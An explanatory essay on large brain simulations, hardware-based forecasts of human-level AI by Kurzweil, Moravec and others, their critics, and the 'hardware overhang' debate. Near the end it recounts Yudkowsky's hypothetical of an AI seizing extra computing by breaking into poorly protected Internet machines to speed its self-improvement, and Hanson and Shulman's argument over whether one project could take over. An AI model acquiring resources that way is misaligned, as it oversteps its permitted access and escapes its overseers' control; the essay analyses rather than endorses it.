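A year later, an international team led by Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany used the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1 per cent of the brain's network according to Quartz. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. Sequoia was only about one and a half times as fast as K on Linpack, yet the network it simulated had 13 times as many synapses. The number of synapses a machine can simulate evidently depends as much on how simple the simulated synapses are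 as on the machine.

Diesmann's team used NEST, a general simulation program that many neuroscientists share, and later improvements to its code made a large difference to its speed. Simulating one second of activity in a network of 520 million neurons had taken 28.5 minutes on JUQUEEN, a supercomputer at Jülich. NEST's developers calculated that a new algorithm would cut this to 5.2 minutes on the same hardware.

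Markram had persuaded the European Commission to back his plan, and the Human Brain Project began in October 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Slashdot's *Why We Should Build a Supercomputer Replica of the Human Brain* quotes *Wired* on Markram's claim that the project could simulate all 86 billion of the brain's neurons and their 100 trillion connections, and that the only obstacle was a lack of ambition.

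In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and its management, and threatened a boycott. An independent review largely upheld their criticisms, and in 2015 the project replaced its leadership, including Markram. It then concentrated on brain atlases, shared data and software, and ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

Blue Brain grew slowly. In 2015 Markram's team published a detailed model of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons. That is three times as many as in 2006, but the human brain has nearly three million times as many. Lack of data was at least as serious an obstacle as lack of computing power, because the team had measured only a small fraction of the connections in the tissue and had to infer the rest from general rules.

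### Fugaku, JUPITER and LineShine

By 2025 a supercomputer could combine Blue Brain's level of detail with the size of Modha's first network. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, worked with Japanese groups to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons with branches, in 86 connected regions, and draws on the institute's databases of real cells and connections. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate, according to Liarokapis (2025) in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

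Compared with IBM's half-mouse run, this model had slightly more neurons and half as many synapses, and ran about a third as fast. Yet Fugaku is about 40,000 times as fast as the 4,096 processors IBM used. Nearly all of the extra computing power went into the model's greater detail. The roadmap's computing estimates for the two kinds of model similarly differ by a factor of 10,000.

The researchers simulated the cortex in its resting state, with no task to perform. They hope to use the simulation for virtual experiments, such as tracking the spread of a seizure or the damage from Alzheimer's disease. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the run a technical milestone that gave the team confidence that it could build much larger models.

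News reports about JUPITER, the exaflop machine at Jülich, overstated what researchers had done. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that Diesmann's team had shown a network could run there with the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cortex, but this was a projection. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran their software on at most 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian machine, with about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. To estimate larger cases, they had four GPUs build their share of a bigger network without running it. They also used a more realistic model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with four million neurons, and 32 older GPUs took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of its activity.

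Chinese researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The Digital Brain project simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs in 2024, and CerebroSim simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses on LineShine in 2026. For the Digital Brain, Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each of about 20,000 small regions and the strength of the connections between regions. Within a region, individual connections were random. The main part of the computation took about 49 minutes, but the researchers did not state how much brain activity that covered.

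They also found a way round the memory limit. The program draws synapses at random and never changes them, so it can discard each one and regenerate it from the same random seed when the next spike arrives. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent. Such a network can't learn, because the program would have to store any change to a synapse. Feng and colleagues left learning out of the model altogether, arguing that biologists don't know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain.

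The researchers compared a healthy version of the model with an epileptic one. A sample of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch fired steadily in the healthy version, but irregularly and in clusters in the epileptic one. This may prove useful for studying epilepsy, but there is not yet much reason to trust the model, because simulations of this kind don't match the signals from brain scans, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

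### A fruit fly and a drink of sugar water

The simulation that came closest to an animal's behaviour needed no supercomputer. In 2024 biologists completed a map of a fruit fly's brain, with every neuron and some 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a network of point neurons, about as simple as those Markram had ridiculed. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which neurons in between were necessary, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions tested.

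This was still a single reflex, without a body or any learning. But it suggests that for some functions an accurate wiring diagram matters more than how many neurons there are or how lifelike they are, and nobody has such a diagram for a mouse or human brain. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, similarly said of the JUPITER plans that researchers can make brain-sized simulations, but "we can't actually build brains".

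A Stanford group is trying to model the human brain without a wiring diagram. It plans to collect brain data for five years and train a model on them as a "digital twin." The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that questions remain about whether this is feasible and how useful it would be.

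## How was hardware growth used to date human-level AI and the singularity?

Futurists who put dates on human-level AI did not wait for a working brain simulation. They took an estimate of the brain's speed, worked out when an affordable computer would match it, and added some years for the software. The argument has five steps:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially.
2. A computer needs a known number of operations per second to do what a brain does.
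3. Affordable machines will therefore reach that speed in a year that anyone can read off the trend.
4. The software will be ready within a known time of the hardware.
5. Human-level AI will therefore arrive by a particular date.

The dates follow only if the claims about growth, the brain and the software are all true, and critics attacked each of them.

### Kurzweil's dates

The most detailed version is in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil used a figure of 10^16 calculations per second for the brain, ten times his highest estimate scaled up from a single brain region. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in the early 2010s, and he told Computerworld that two machines just announced in Japan would reach it by 2010.

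A $1,000 computer would take longer to reach 10^16 calculations per second. Personal computers did somewhat more than 10^9 in 2005, and Kurzweil's chart showed $1,000 buying 10^16 in 2025. He brought the date forward to about 2020 for two reasons. Chips built for one kind of repetitive calculation, such as video game graphics chips, could provide a thousand times more computing per dollar, which he thought would save about eight years. And at least 99 per cent of the computing capacity connected to the Internet was idle, so using it could add another factor of 100 to 1,000.

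In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. He thought the software was even more important, and allowed about a decade after the hardware arrived to develop it. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also made a bet on that date.

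The year 2045 comes from a separate calculation, which compares all the computing hardware the world buys in a year with all human brains. Kurzweil assumed ten billion people, and expected annual spending on computing to reach $1 trillion by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each:

All human brains: 10^10 people × 10^16 = 10^26 calculations per second

New hardware in the early 2030s: 10^9 purchases × 10^17 = 10^26

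New hardware in the mid-2040s: 10^9 purchases × 10^26 = 10^35

Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s, each year's new machines would equal humanity in raw computing power. He did not count this as the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. He dated the singularity to 2045 because he expected the hardware built that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

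AI Impacts could find no reason for the factor of a billion. The date should be more than ten years earlier if machines that merely equal humanity would transform the world, and if they would not, it is unclear why the transformation would come at a billionfold lead. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objected that an exponential curve has no special point, so the singularity always looks near. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil answered that he had never meant a point of infinite growth. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see. This clarifies the metaphor but still does not give the singularity an exact date.

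### Vinge, Moravec and Rattner

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea of a singularity in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* quotes his prediction that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive "within thirty years", and Markoff (2016) gives his range as 2005 to 2030. Vinge based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware, but he gave no estimate of his own for the brain's computing power and no separate date for the software. He also wrote that if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the singularity might never happen.

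Vinge used "singularity" for a point at which "our old models must be discarded". In his account, machines cleverer than people design still cleverer ones, and humans lose control of progress. This requires the further assumption that growth in intelligence will reinforce itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) finds too little support for that assumption. Kurzweil's date of 2045 does not depend on it, because he derived the date by extending a price trend.

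Moravec's version used the lower estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and in a 1999 book he expected robots with human-level intelligence by about 2040. He also had an explanation for why decades of faster computers had produced so little AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became cheaper and researchers got smaller ones of their own, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second. It started to double every year only after 1990, and reached 500 million by 1998. Moravec concluded that the slow progress up to then was a poor guide to the future.

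Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, spoke at the company's conference in August 2008. When Intel announced the speech, it predicted that the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050. Rattner said technology was advancing at an accelerating rate, but he gave no estimate of the brain's speed that could be used to check that date.

| Forecaster | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Affordable hardware | Human-level AI |
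|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | none given | none given | 2005 to 2030 (superhuman) |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10^14 | 2020s | about 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | about 2020 | 2029 |
| Rattner, 2008 | none given | none given | by 2050 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain was one hundredth of Kurzweil's, yet he expected human-level AI eleven years later than Kurzweil did. Their assumptions about hardware growth and software affected their dates more than their brain estimates did.

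### How long can the growth last?

The usual objection to the growth premise is that exponential growth always runs into a limit. In *Appendix L*, Bess compares such growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which also proceeds by doubling and cannot do so for long.

Kurzweil agreed that any single technology levels off, but he argued that another then takes over. Computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits built from molecules to come next. According to Denning (2017), he projected that growth would continue this way for another hundred years, with a jump to a new technology every couple of decades. The past transitions are some evidence that there will be another, but they don't show that it will arrive on time. By late 2026 chipmakers were stacking silicon chips,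 but nobody was selling a molecular computer.

A more damaging objection concerns Kurzweil's growth rate. In *The Singularity*, an earlier talk, he explained why he thought computing power doubled every 12 months. Every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled and the transistors ran twice as fast, so the chip's power quadrupled. Half of that growth came from clock speeds, which stopped rising at about the time his book came out. Kurzweil had noticed that Intel's chips were running hot and that the company was turning to several processors per chip, and he expected parallel computing to keep the trend going. But the extra processors are made from the extra transistors, which he had already counted.

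The calculation for 2045 requires much faster growth still. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computing power that $1,000 buys has to rise from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Kurzweil also gave a figure of 10^20 for the early 2030s, which includes specialised chips and borrowed Internet capacity. Starting from that figure, the doubling time is about eight months. He justified such rates by claiming that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, a claim quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Epoch AI found much slower growth for graphics cards between 2006 and 2021, with a doubling time of 2.5 years. At that rate, 30 doublings take 75 years.

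### What if the brain figure is wrong?

Estimates of the brain's speed differ by many orders of magnitude. Kurzweil argued that even if his own estimate was much too low, his forecast would change little, because computing power grows exponentially. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the singularity would come only about eight years later.

The reply is valid, but it depends on the very short doubling times he projected. The table compares his estimates of the delay with estimates based on two measured rates of growth in speed per dollar: Epoch's rate for AI chips from 2023 to 2025 and its slower rate for graphics cards.

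| The brain figure is too low by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay (years) | Delay with a 1.7-year doubling | Delay with a 2.5-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| 1 million | 15 | 34 | 50 |
| 1 billion | 21 | 51 | 75 |

The middle row corresponds to a disagreement about how much computing power AI needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in their roadmap that a brain simulation tracking voltages in every part of each neuron would need 10^22 flop/s, a million times Kurzweil's 10^16. On the slower trend, someone who thinks AI needs that much detail would expect the hardware half a century after Kurzweil's date.

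### Why Kurzweil expected the software in time

Kurzweil expected researchers to develop the software by scanning the brain, working out what each region does, and writing programs that do the same. He pointed out that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data were both doubling every year, and he thought that models followed soon after the data. He told Computerworld that accurate simulations of every region by the late 2020s were a conservative expectation.

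His best example was the University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum. The researchers tested it with a standard learning experiment. If a puff of air hits a person's eye each time a tone sounds, after one or two hundred repetitions the person blinks at the tone alone, and unlearns the habit when the puffs stop. After the researchers adjusted its settings, the simulation learned and unlearned in much the same way. When they deleted parts of the network, its behaviour changed much as rabbits' behaviour does after similar injuries.

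Kurzweil's book also shows how much of the brain had yet to be modeled. Vision is among the most closely studied brain functions, but in 2005 scientists had preliminary models of only two of its areas, with 36 more to go. The cerebellum was easier to model because its wiring repeats the same pattern billions of times.

The weakness in this argument is the step from data to understanding. A scanner whose resolution doubles every year collects far more data within a decade, but nobody had shown that the number of regions scientists could explain grew at a similar rate. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. The ten-year delay was a guess, although he presented it alongside dates he had calculated.

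### Allen and Greaves: "The Singularity Isn't Near"

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the fullest case against the software premise in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011). They wrote that Kurzweil's timeline would "absolutely require a massive acceleration" in the scientific understanding of the brain. They argued that running existing programs faster would not be enough, because someone would have to write much cleverer ones.

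Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get such software, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out step by step. One was to understand the brain in detail, which they thought science had barely begun to do. They also thought this science advances irregularly, since discoveries such as long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use, came at unpredictable times and changed what researchers thought they had to explain. In their view, progress also tended to slow down because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find they have to learn, an effect they named the complexity brake. The Dish quotes their main evidence, that a closer look at the brain reveals more variation between its neurons.

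Another proposed route to human-level AI was to copy a brain without understanding it. The objection was that a scan shows the brain's parts and their connections but not how the parts behave. This was compared to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, which doesn't show how the muscles, feathers and nerves work together in the air.

The remaining possibility was to build an intelligent program from scratch. Allen and Greaves replied that AI programs were brittle. For example, a program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in any other game. They also saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially, and they expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

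### Kurzweil's reply

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, since he cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil had written the book to answer critics of that essay, who had argued that software was stuck and that the brain was too complicated.

On software, he quoted a report by advisers to the US president about a production-planning problem. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of 43 million times. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example shows that software does not always lag behind hardware. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the planning problem had an exact mathematical definition and programmers already knew a slow way to solve it.

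Kurzweil answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, but much of it repeats. He estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain. Those 25 million bytes can't specify each of the brain's hundred trillion connections separately, so most of the wiring must come from simple rules that the growing brain applies over and over, as in the cerebellum.

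This is a good argument that a fairly short description of the brain exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it soon. A genome produces a brain only inside a growing body, and much of the brain's development depends on that body's chemistry. A newborn's brain then needs years of experience to learn what an adult knows. Someone reading the genome would have to understand all of this before the 25 million bytes were useful.

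Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended the idea of copying the brain, arguing that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Later evidence is mixed. The success of the fruit-fly model, built from a wiring diagram, supports Cannon. But as Allen and Greaves would have expected, by 2020 nobody had turned the roundworm's much simpler diagram into a simulation that reproduced the worm's general behavior.

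Neither side had a measure of how far brain science had come or how far it had to go. AI Impacts criticized Allen and Greaves for this, because slow progress over a long distance doesn't by itself rule out arrival by 2045. Allen and Greaves were right that Kurzweil had no good grounds for a delay of ten years, but they had no better grounds for the end of the century. Both sides also focused mostly on the brain. Allen and Greaves gave the least attention to building AI without copying a brain, which is closer to the path that AI took after 2012.

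### Did Kurzweil choose his trends?

Kurzweil presented the growth of computing as one case of a general law of accelerating returns and filled a chapter with charts of exponential progress, from memory prices to gene databases. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that he left out technologies that didn't fit the law.

Readers who discussed the review gave examples of areas that had not improved exponentially. The speed record for crewed aircraft dated from 1976, and airlines had retired Concorde without a faster successor. Readers also cited nuclear power, drug discovery and construction costs. One of Kurzweil's own charts showed processor clock speeds, which levelled off around the time of publication.

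Some of the replies were fair. Aircraft designers could probably build a faster airliner if enough passengers would pay for it, and satellites had taken over much of the work of the fastest spy planes. Cars had become much safer without becoming faster. A technology can improve on one measure while staying flat on another, and Kurzweil's defenders pointed out that he cared about computing per dollar, which kept rising after clock speeds leveled off.

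A law like this is also hard to refute if its proponent can change the measure. In later interviews, Kurzweil predicted that solar power would dominate within 16 years, on the grounds that the amount installed was growing exponentially. But energy per dollar, the measure closest to the one he used for computers, was doubling only about once a decade.

Kurzweil's choice of which trends to chart matters less for the hardware premise behind his AI dates, because anyone can check the price of computing directly without a general law. It matters more for the software, which he dated using trends in scanner resolution and database size. Both depend heavily on electronics, and nobody had charted progress in the software itself.

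### The Uncertain Future

In 2009 the Singularity Institute tried to replace single dates with probabilities by releasing a web application, The Uncertain Future. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a Californian nonprofit that studied the risks of AI. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explained that well-known futurists usually told one story about the future. Kurzweil, for instance, gave ranges of dates without saying how likely they were.

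The application split the question into parts and asked users for a probability distribution for each. Users estimated how likely it was that human-level AI was possible, when Moore's law would level off, how much computing a brain simulation would need, how much money the best-funded project would have, and when scientists would know enough about the brain. To help them, the site summarised expert opinion. On Moore's law, the choices ranged from Gordon Moore, whose remarks in 2005 suggested a limit between about 2015 and 2025, to Kurzweil, who expected the cost of computing to keep falling for at least a century.

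Users could load a distribution for the brain's computing power based on Kurzweil's estimates of 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. According to the site, this was about the speed of the ten fastest supercomputers of 2008, and if the world did not yet have enough hardware, it soon would. The alternative distribution was based on Bostrom's figure of 2 × 10^19, which would need a machine some 10,000 times faster than the best of 2008. Such a machine might arrive around 2035.

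These distributions were lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. The one for Kurzweil had its centre at 10^14.5 and a standard deviation of one power of ten. The one for Bostrom had its centre at 10^19.3 and a standard deviation of three. They give very different chances that a machine of a given speed is fast enough:

| Machine's speed | Kurzweil's distribution | Bostrom's distribution |
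|---|---|---|
| 10^15 flop/s (Roadrunner) | 69% | 8% |
| 10^18 flop/s (Frontier) | over 99.9% | 33% |

*A5 Math* describes how the application combined the answers for "neuromorphic" AI, meaning AI modelled on the brain. For each year up to 2070 it multiplied three probabilities:

P(AI) = P(possible in principle) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough knowledge of the brain)

A user might put the chance that AI is possible at 90 per cent, the chance of enough hardware by 2030 at 60 per cent, and the chance of enough knowledge by then at 30 per cent. The resulting chance of AI by 2030 would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16 per cent.

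For the hardware term, the application divided the computing needed by the project's budget and checked whether a dollar would buy that much. If a brain needs 10^18 flop/s and the project has $1 billion, for example, a dollar has to buy 1 billion flop/s. Roadrunner, at about 9 million flop/s per dollar, would have failed this test, while Frontier, at 2.2 billion, would have passed. In the application, the computing a dollar could buy grew exponentially at first and then approached a ceiling that depended on the user's answer about Moore's law.

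Later stages added AI that does not imitate the brain, the chance of a nuclear war or other disaster, and the possibility that people with enhanced intelligence would speed up research. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that, for many users, the future they thought most likely turned out to have less than half of their total probability. This happens because the probabilities of the separate claims are multiplied. If someone is 70 per cent confident in each of Kurzweil's claims about growth, the brain and the software, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 34 per cent.

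The hardware and brain science requirements often aren't independent, as The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* admitted. A simulation that has to copy every neuron will need more of both than one that can use a rough model. Suppose there is an even chance that a rough model is enough, and that by 2030 both requirements will be met if it is and neither if it isn't. The true chance of AI by then is 50 per cent, but the application would multiply one half by one half and show 25 per cent. It therefore made both very early AI and very long delays look less likely than the user's own beliefs implied.

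### How the hardware dates did

Kurzweil was nearly right about supercomputers. In November 2011, the K computer became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass 10^16 flop/s. This was a year later than he had told Computerworld, but it fit his book's forecast of "early in the next decade".

He was much too optimistic about $1,000 computers, though in 2008 his forecast looked achievable. Five Radeon HD 4850 cards cost about $1,000 and had a combined FP32 peak of 5 teraflops. Steady exponential growth from 10^9 calculations per second in 2005 to 10^16 in 2025 gives about 0.01 teraflops for 2008, so the cards' peak was hundreds of times higher than his forecast required.

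To reach 10^16 by 2020, the new graphics cards needed to improve another 2,000-fold. That meant eleven doublings in twelve years, or one every 13 months, as fast as the supercomputer record had grown since 1997. Applying the supercomputer trend to the cards would therefore have given Kurzweil's date. But the record had grown partly because owners bought bigger machines. If speed per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, the same improvement would take until about 2035.

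The table gives peak speeds per $1,000 at list price for two Nvidia cards, the GeForce RTX 3080 (2020, $699) and the RTX 5080 (2025, $999). Kurzweil's 10^16 is 10,000 teraflops.

| Precision | 2020 (teraflops per $1,000) | 2025 (teraflops per $1,000) | Shortfall from 10^16 in 2020 | Shortfall in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 15,000-fold | 11,000-fold |
| FP32 | 43 | 56 | 235-fold | 178-fold |
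| FP16, tensor cores | 170 | 225 | 59-fold | 44-fold |
| 4-bit, tensor cores | 681 (whole numbers) | 901 (FP4) | 15-fold | 11-fold |

The FP16 row is probably the fairest test, because tensor cores are the kind of specialised circuit that Kurzweil expected to bring the date forward. Adjusting for inflation makes a small difference. A thousand dollars in 2005 was worth about $1,300 in 2020, which would reduce that year's FP16 shortfall from 59-fold to about 44-fold. Buyers often had to pay more than the list price for both cards, which would make the shortfall larger.

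Moravec's forecast was more accurate. He predicted that a cheap machine would reach 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. At the start of the decade, $1,000 worth of graphics card exceeded that figure in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), but in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) it still reached only about half of it in 2025.

Kurzweil and Moravec were both too optimistic about memory. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, by around 2018, when that sum bought roughly 100 gigabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of the 100 terabytes that Moravec thought a brain would need.

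If speed per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 flop/s in FP16 between about 2034 and 2039, and in FP32 between about 2038 and 2044.

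## What was expected to happen if the hardware came before the software?

By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, supercomputers had been fast enough for human-level AI since 2005, but nobody knew how to write the program. A few writers argued that because computers got cheaper every year, the later the software was discovered, the larger and more sudden its effects would be. They used the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which much more computing power is available than advanced AI needs, so that AI could spread or speed up quickly once the software exists.

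In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that AI might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face, and that computers as powerful as a brain might arrive well before anyone could program them to think. Someone might then emulate a brain instead. Copies of the emulation, which Hanson called an upload, would not need raising or training. Their population could grow as fast as factories built hardware for them, and wages would fall.

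### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg, co-author of the brain emulation roadmap, explicitly linked late software to sudden change. They began with an argument, similar to Moravec's, that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, allowing two decades for the software.

Shulman and Sandberg doubted that the software would promptly follow the hardware. Sandberg (2010) summarised their evidence in *Why early singularities are softer*. Faster hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often helped more. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that AI depends on rare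 insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 people probably can't achieve as much in one year as 1,000 people can in ten.

The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. While researchers wait for the missing insights, hardware keeps improving and passes the level that a human-level program needs.
2. When they finally have the program, they can afford far more computing than one copy uses.
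3. They can therefore run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version.
4. The copies can work on AI themselves, and the more of them there are, the sooner they improve the program.

If the software is easy, by contrast, researchers will succeed as soon as they can afford a machine that is barely fast enough. They will have no computing power left over for more copies, and the supply of new hardware will limit progress after that. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. A late but smooth singularity seemed hard to argue for coherently.

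That conclusion doesn't account for people who expect AI to be late because it needs an enormous amount of computing. Someone who thinks AI requires detailed brain emulation can expect hardware to be the last obstacle, however long it takes. In the simulations in Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), emulations that arrive late are more likely to run into limits on computing, although extreme surpluses of computing power are also possible.

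### One program on three machines

Suppose a program needs 10^16 flop/s, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, to think at human speed. Its discoverers have sole use of the largest machine of the day, and the program runs on it with no loss of efficiency. They can use extra computing power to run more copies or a faster one, but they do not improve the program.

| Largest machine (flop/s) | Copies at human speed | Speed of a single copy | Time it takes to do a year's thinking |
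|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1 | human speed | 1 year |
| 10^18 | 100 | 100 times human | 3.7 days |
| 10^20 | 10,000 | 10,000 times human | 53 minutes |

The K computer passed the first of these speeds on Linpack in 2011, and Frontier passed the second in 2022. At the Department of Energy's price of $1 million per megawatt-year, the electricity to run one artificial researcher on K would have cost about $13 million a year. Frontier could have run 100 of them for about $210,000 a year each. Neither figure includes the price of the machine. If the program had been discovered in 2011, it would have been a scientific sensation with little immediate economic effect, but by 2022 it could have staffed a laboratory.

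If the software were discovered early, the number of copies would grow only as fast as computing got cheaper. If speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years, a budget that pays for one copy at first will pay for 100 after 11 to 17 years, which gives people time to adjust.

It is generous to assume that copies and speed are interchangeable. Separate copies hardly need to communicate, but each needs its own memory. At Moravec's 100 terabytes per brain, 100 copies would fill Frontier's 10 petabytes. A single fast copy needs less memory, but its work has to be divided among many processors that constantly exchange messages.

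The example also assumes that the first successful program is as efficient as Kurzweil thought possible. If the program needed 10^20 flop/s to run at human speed, a machine with 10^18 would run it at a hundredth of that speed, and there would be no overhang. Whether there is an overhang depends on how much computing the first successful program needs, which estimates of the brain's speed don't determine.

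Shulman and Sandberg's explanation for late software also implies a limit on what the copies could achieve. If 10,000 human researchers can't do ten years' work in one because each step depends on the last, 10,000 artificial ones will have the same trouble. Running them faster would speed up their thinking but not experiments in the physical world. Experiments on AI programs mostly take computing time, which would have to be shared with the copies.

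### The debate of 2008

Two years before the paper, Hanson had debated these questions on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky (2008) used the term "hardware overhang" in *Hard Takeoff* and described several resources that an AI might suddenly be able to exploit.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It might get more computing power by breaking into badly protected machines across the Internet, or simply by renting it. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI improve itself only ten times faster, but that would still cut the fifty years to five. Each improvement would also run on far more hardware and help to produce the next. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction can sustain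 itself.

Another factor was speed. A neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, while processors of the time ran at 2 gigahertz. Yudkowsky suspected that a medium-sized cluster with the right software could think much faster than a person, even if it did fewer total operations per second than a brain. He thought the brain does so much in parallel mostly to make up for its slow parts.

The ratio of the two rates is 20 million, but no cluster could approach that speed-up if its processors had to keep exchanging results. At Roadrunner's delay of 8.78 microseconds per message, a program that needed one message for every hundredth of a second of human thought could run at most about 1,100 times faster than a person. That would still be a very large advantage if the right software existed. The brain simulations that supercomputers had run by late 2026 are little evidence of whether such software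 exists, because they were designed to copy neurons rather than to find a more efficient way to think.

Yudkowsky didn't expect hardware alone to do much. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a large database of hand-coded facts and rules, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. His case for a sudden change rested mainly on an AI's ability to rewrite its own software, and he called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor". He refused to calculate how fast the change would be, because each step would amplify small irregularities.

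Hanson expected the gains to spread through the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, likens the process he expected to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies and each improvement enabled others. His most detailed case was brain emulation. He thought dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead. Its first emulations would be expensive, and it would sell them as soon as they cost less than the human workers they could replace. Rivals would copy what leaked out, and the whole economy would settle into a faster rate of growth.

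Shulman replied that the leader would do better to put its emulations to work on improving emulation. He set out a small model with three quantities: the research done so far (s, in researcher-years), the hardware available (h), and the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run (e), which rises as research accumulates:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The left-hand side is the rate at which research accumulates, and the right-hand side is the number of researchers at work. With 100 times the hardware, the same series of improvements takes a hundredth of the time, so an overhang could compress decades of progress into months. Whatever the amount of hardware, progress accelerates only if doubling the accumulated research more than doubles the number of researchers each machine can run. If it less than doubles that number, each further doubling of the research takes longer than the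 last.

Hanson objected that an emulation used for research can't also be rented out, so the leader gives up rental income to use its emulations as researchers, a cost comparable to the cash its rivals pay for theirs. Rivals with money could invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research.

Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that one project would take over the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that change would be sudden. If the program leaked to a hundred companies, they would fill the world's spare computers with copies at least as quickly as a single owner could. Hanson had also predicted that the first emulations would be wasteful, and that engineers would easily find savings of several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold saving has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in hardware. The change could therefore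 still be sudden even if the first emulation used all the computing its makers could afford, unless the savings took years to find.

### Later versions

The Singularity Institute kept the idea and made it less dependent on forecasts. Salamon (2011) listed speed and copying among four reasons to expect a rapid transition after the first human-level AI, and noted that speed matters most if software is the bottleneck. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware trends determine progress in software. The overhang requires only that hardware be plentiful whenever the software arrives.

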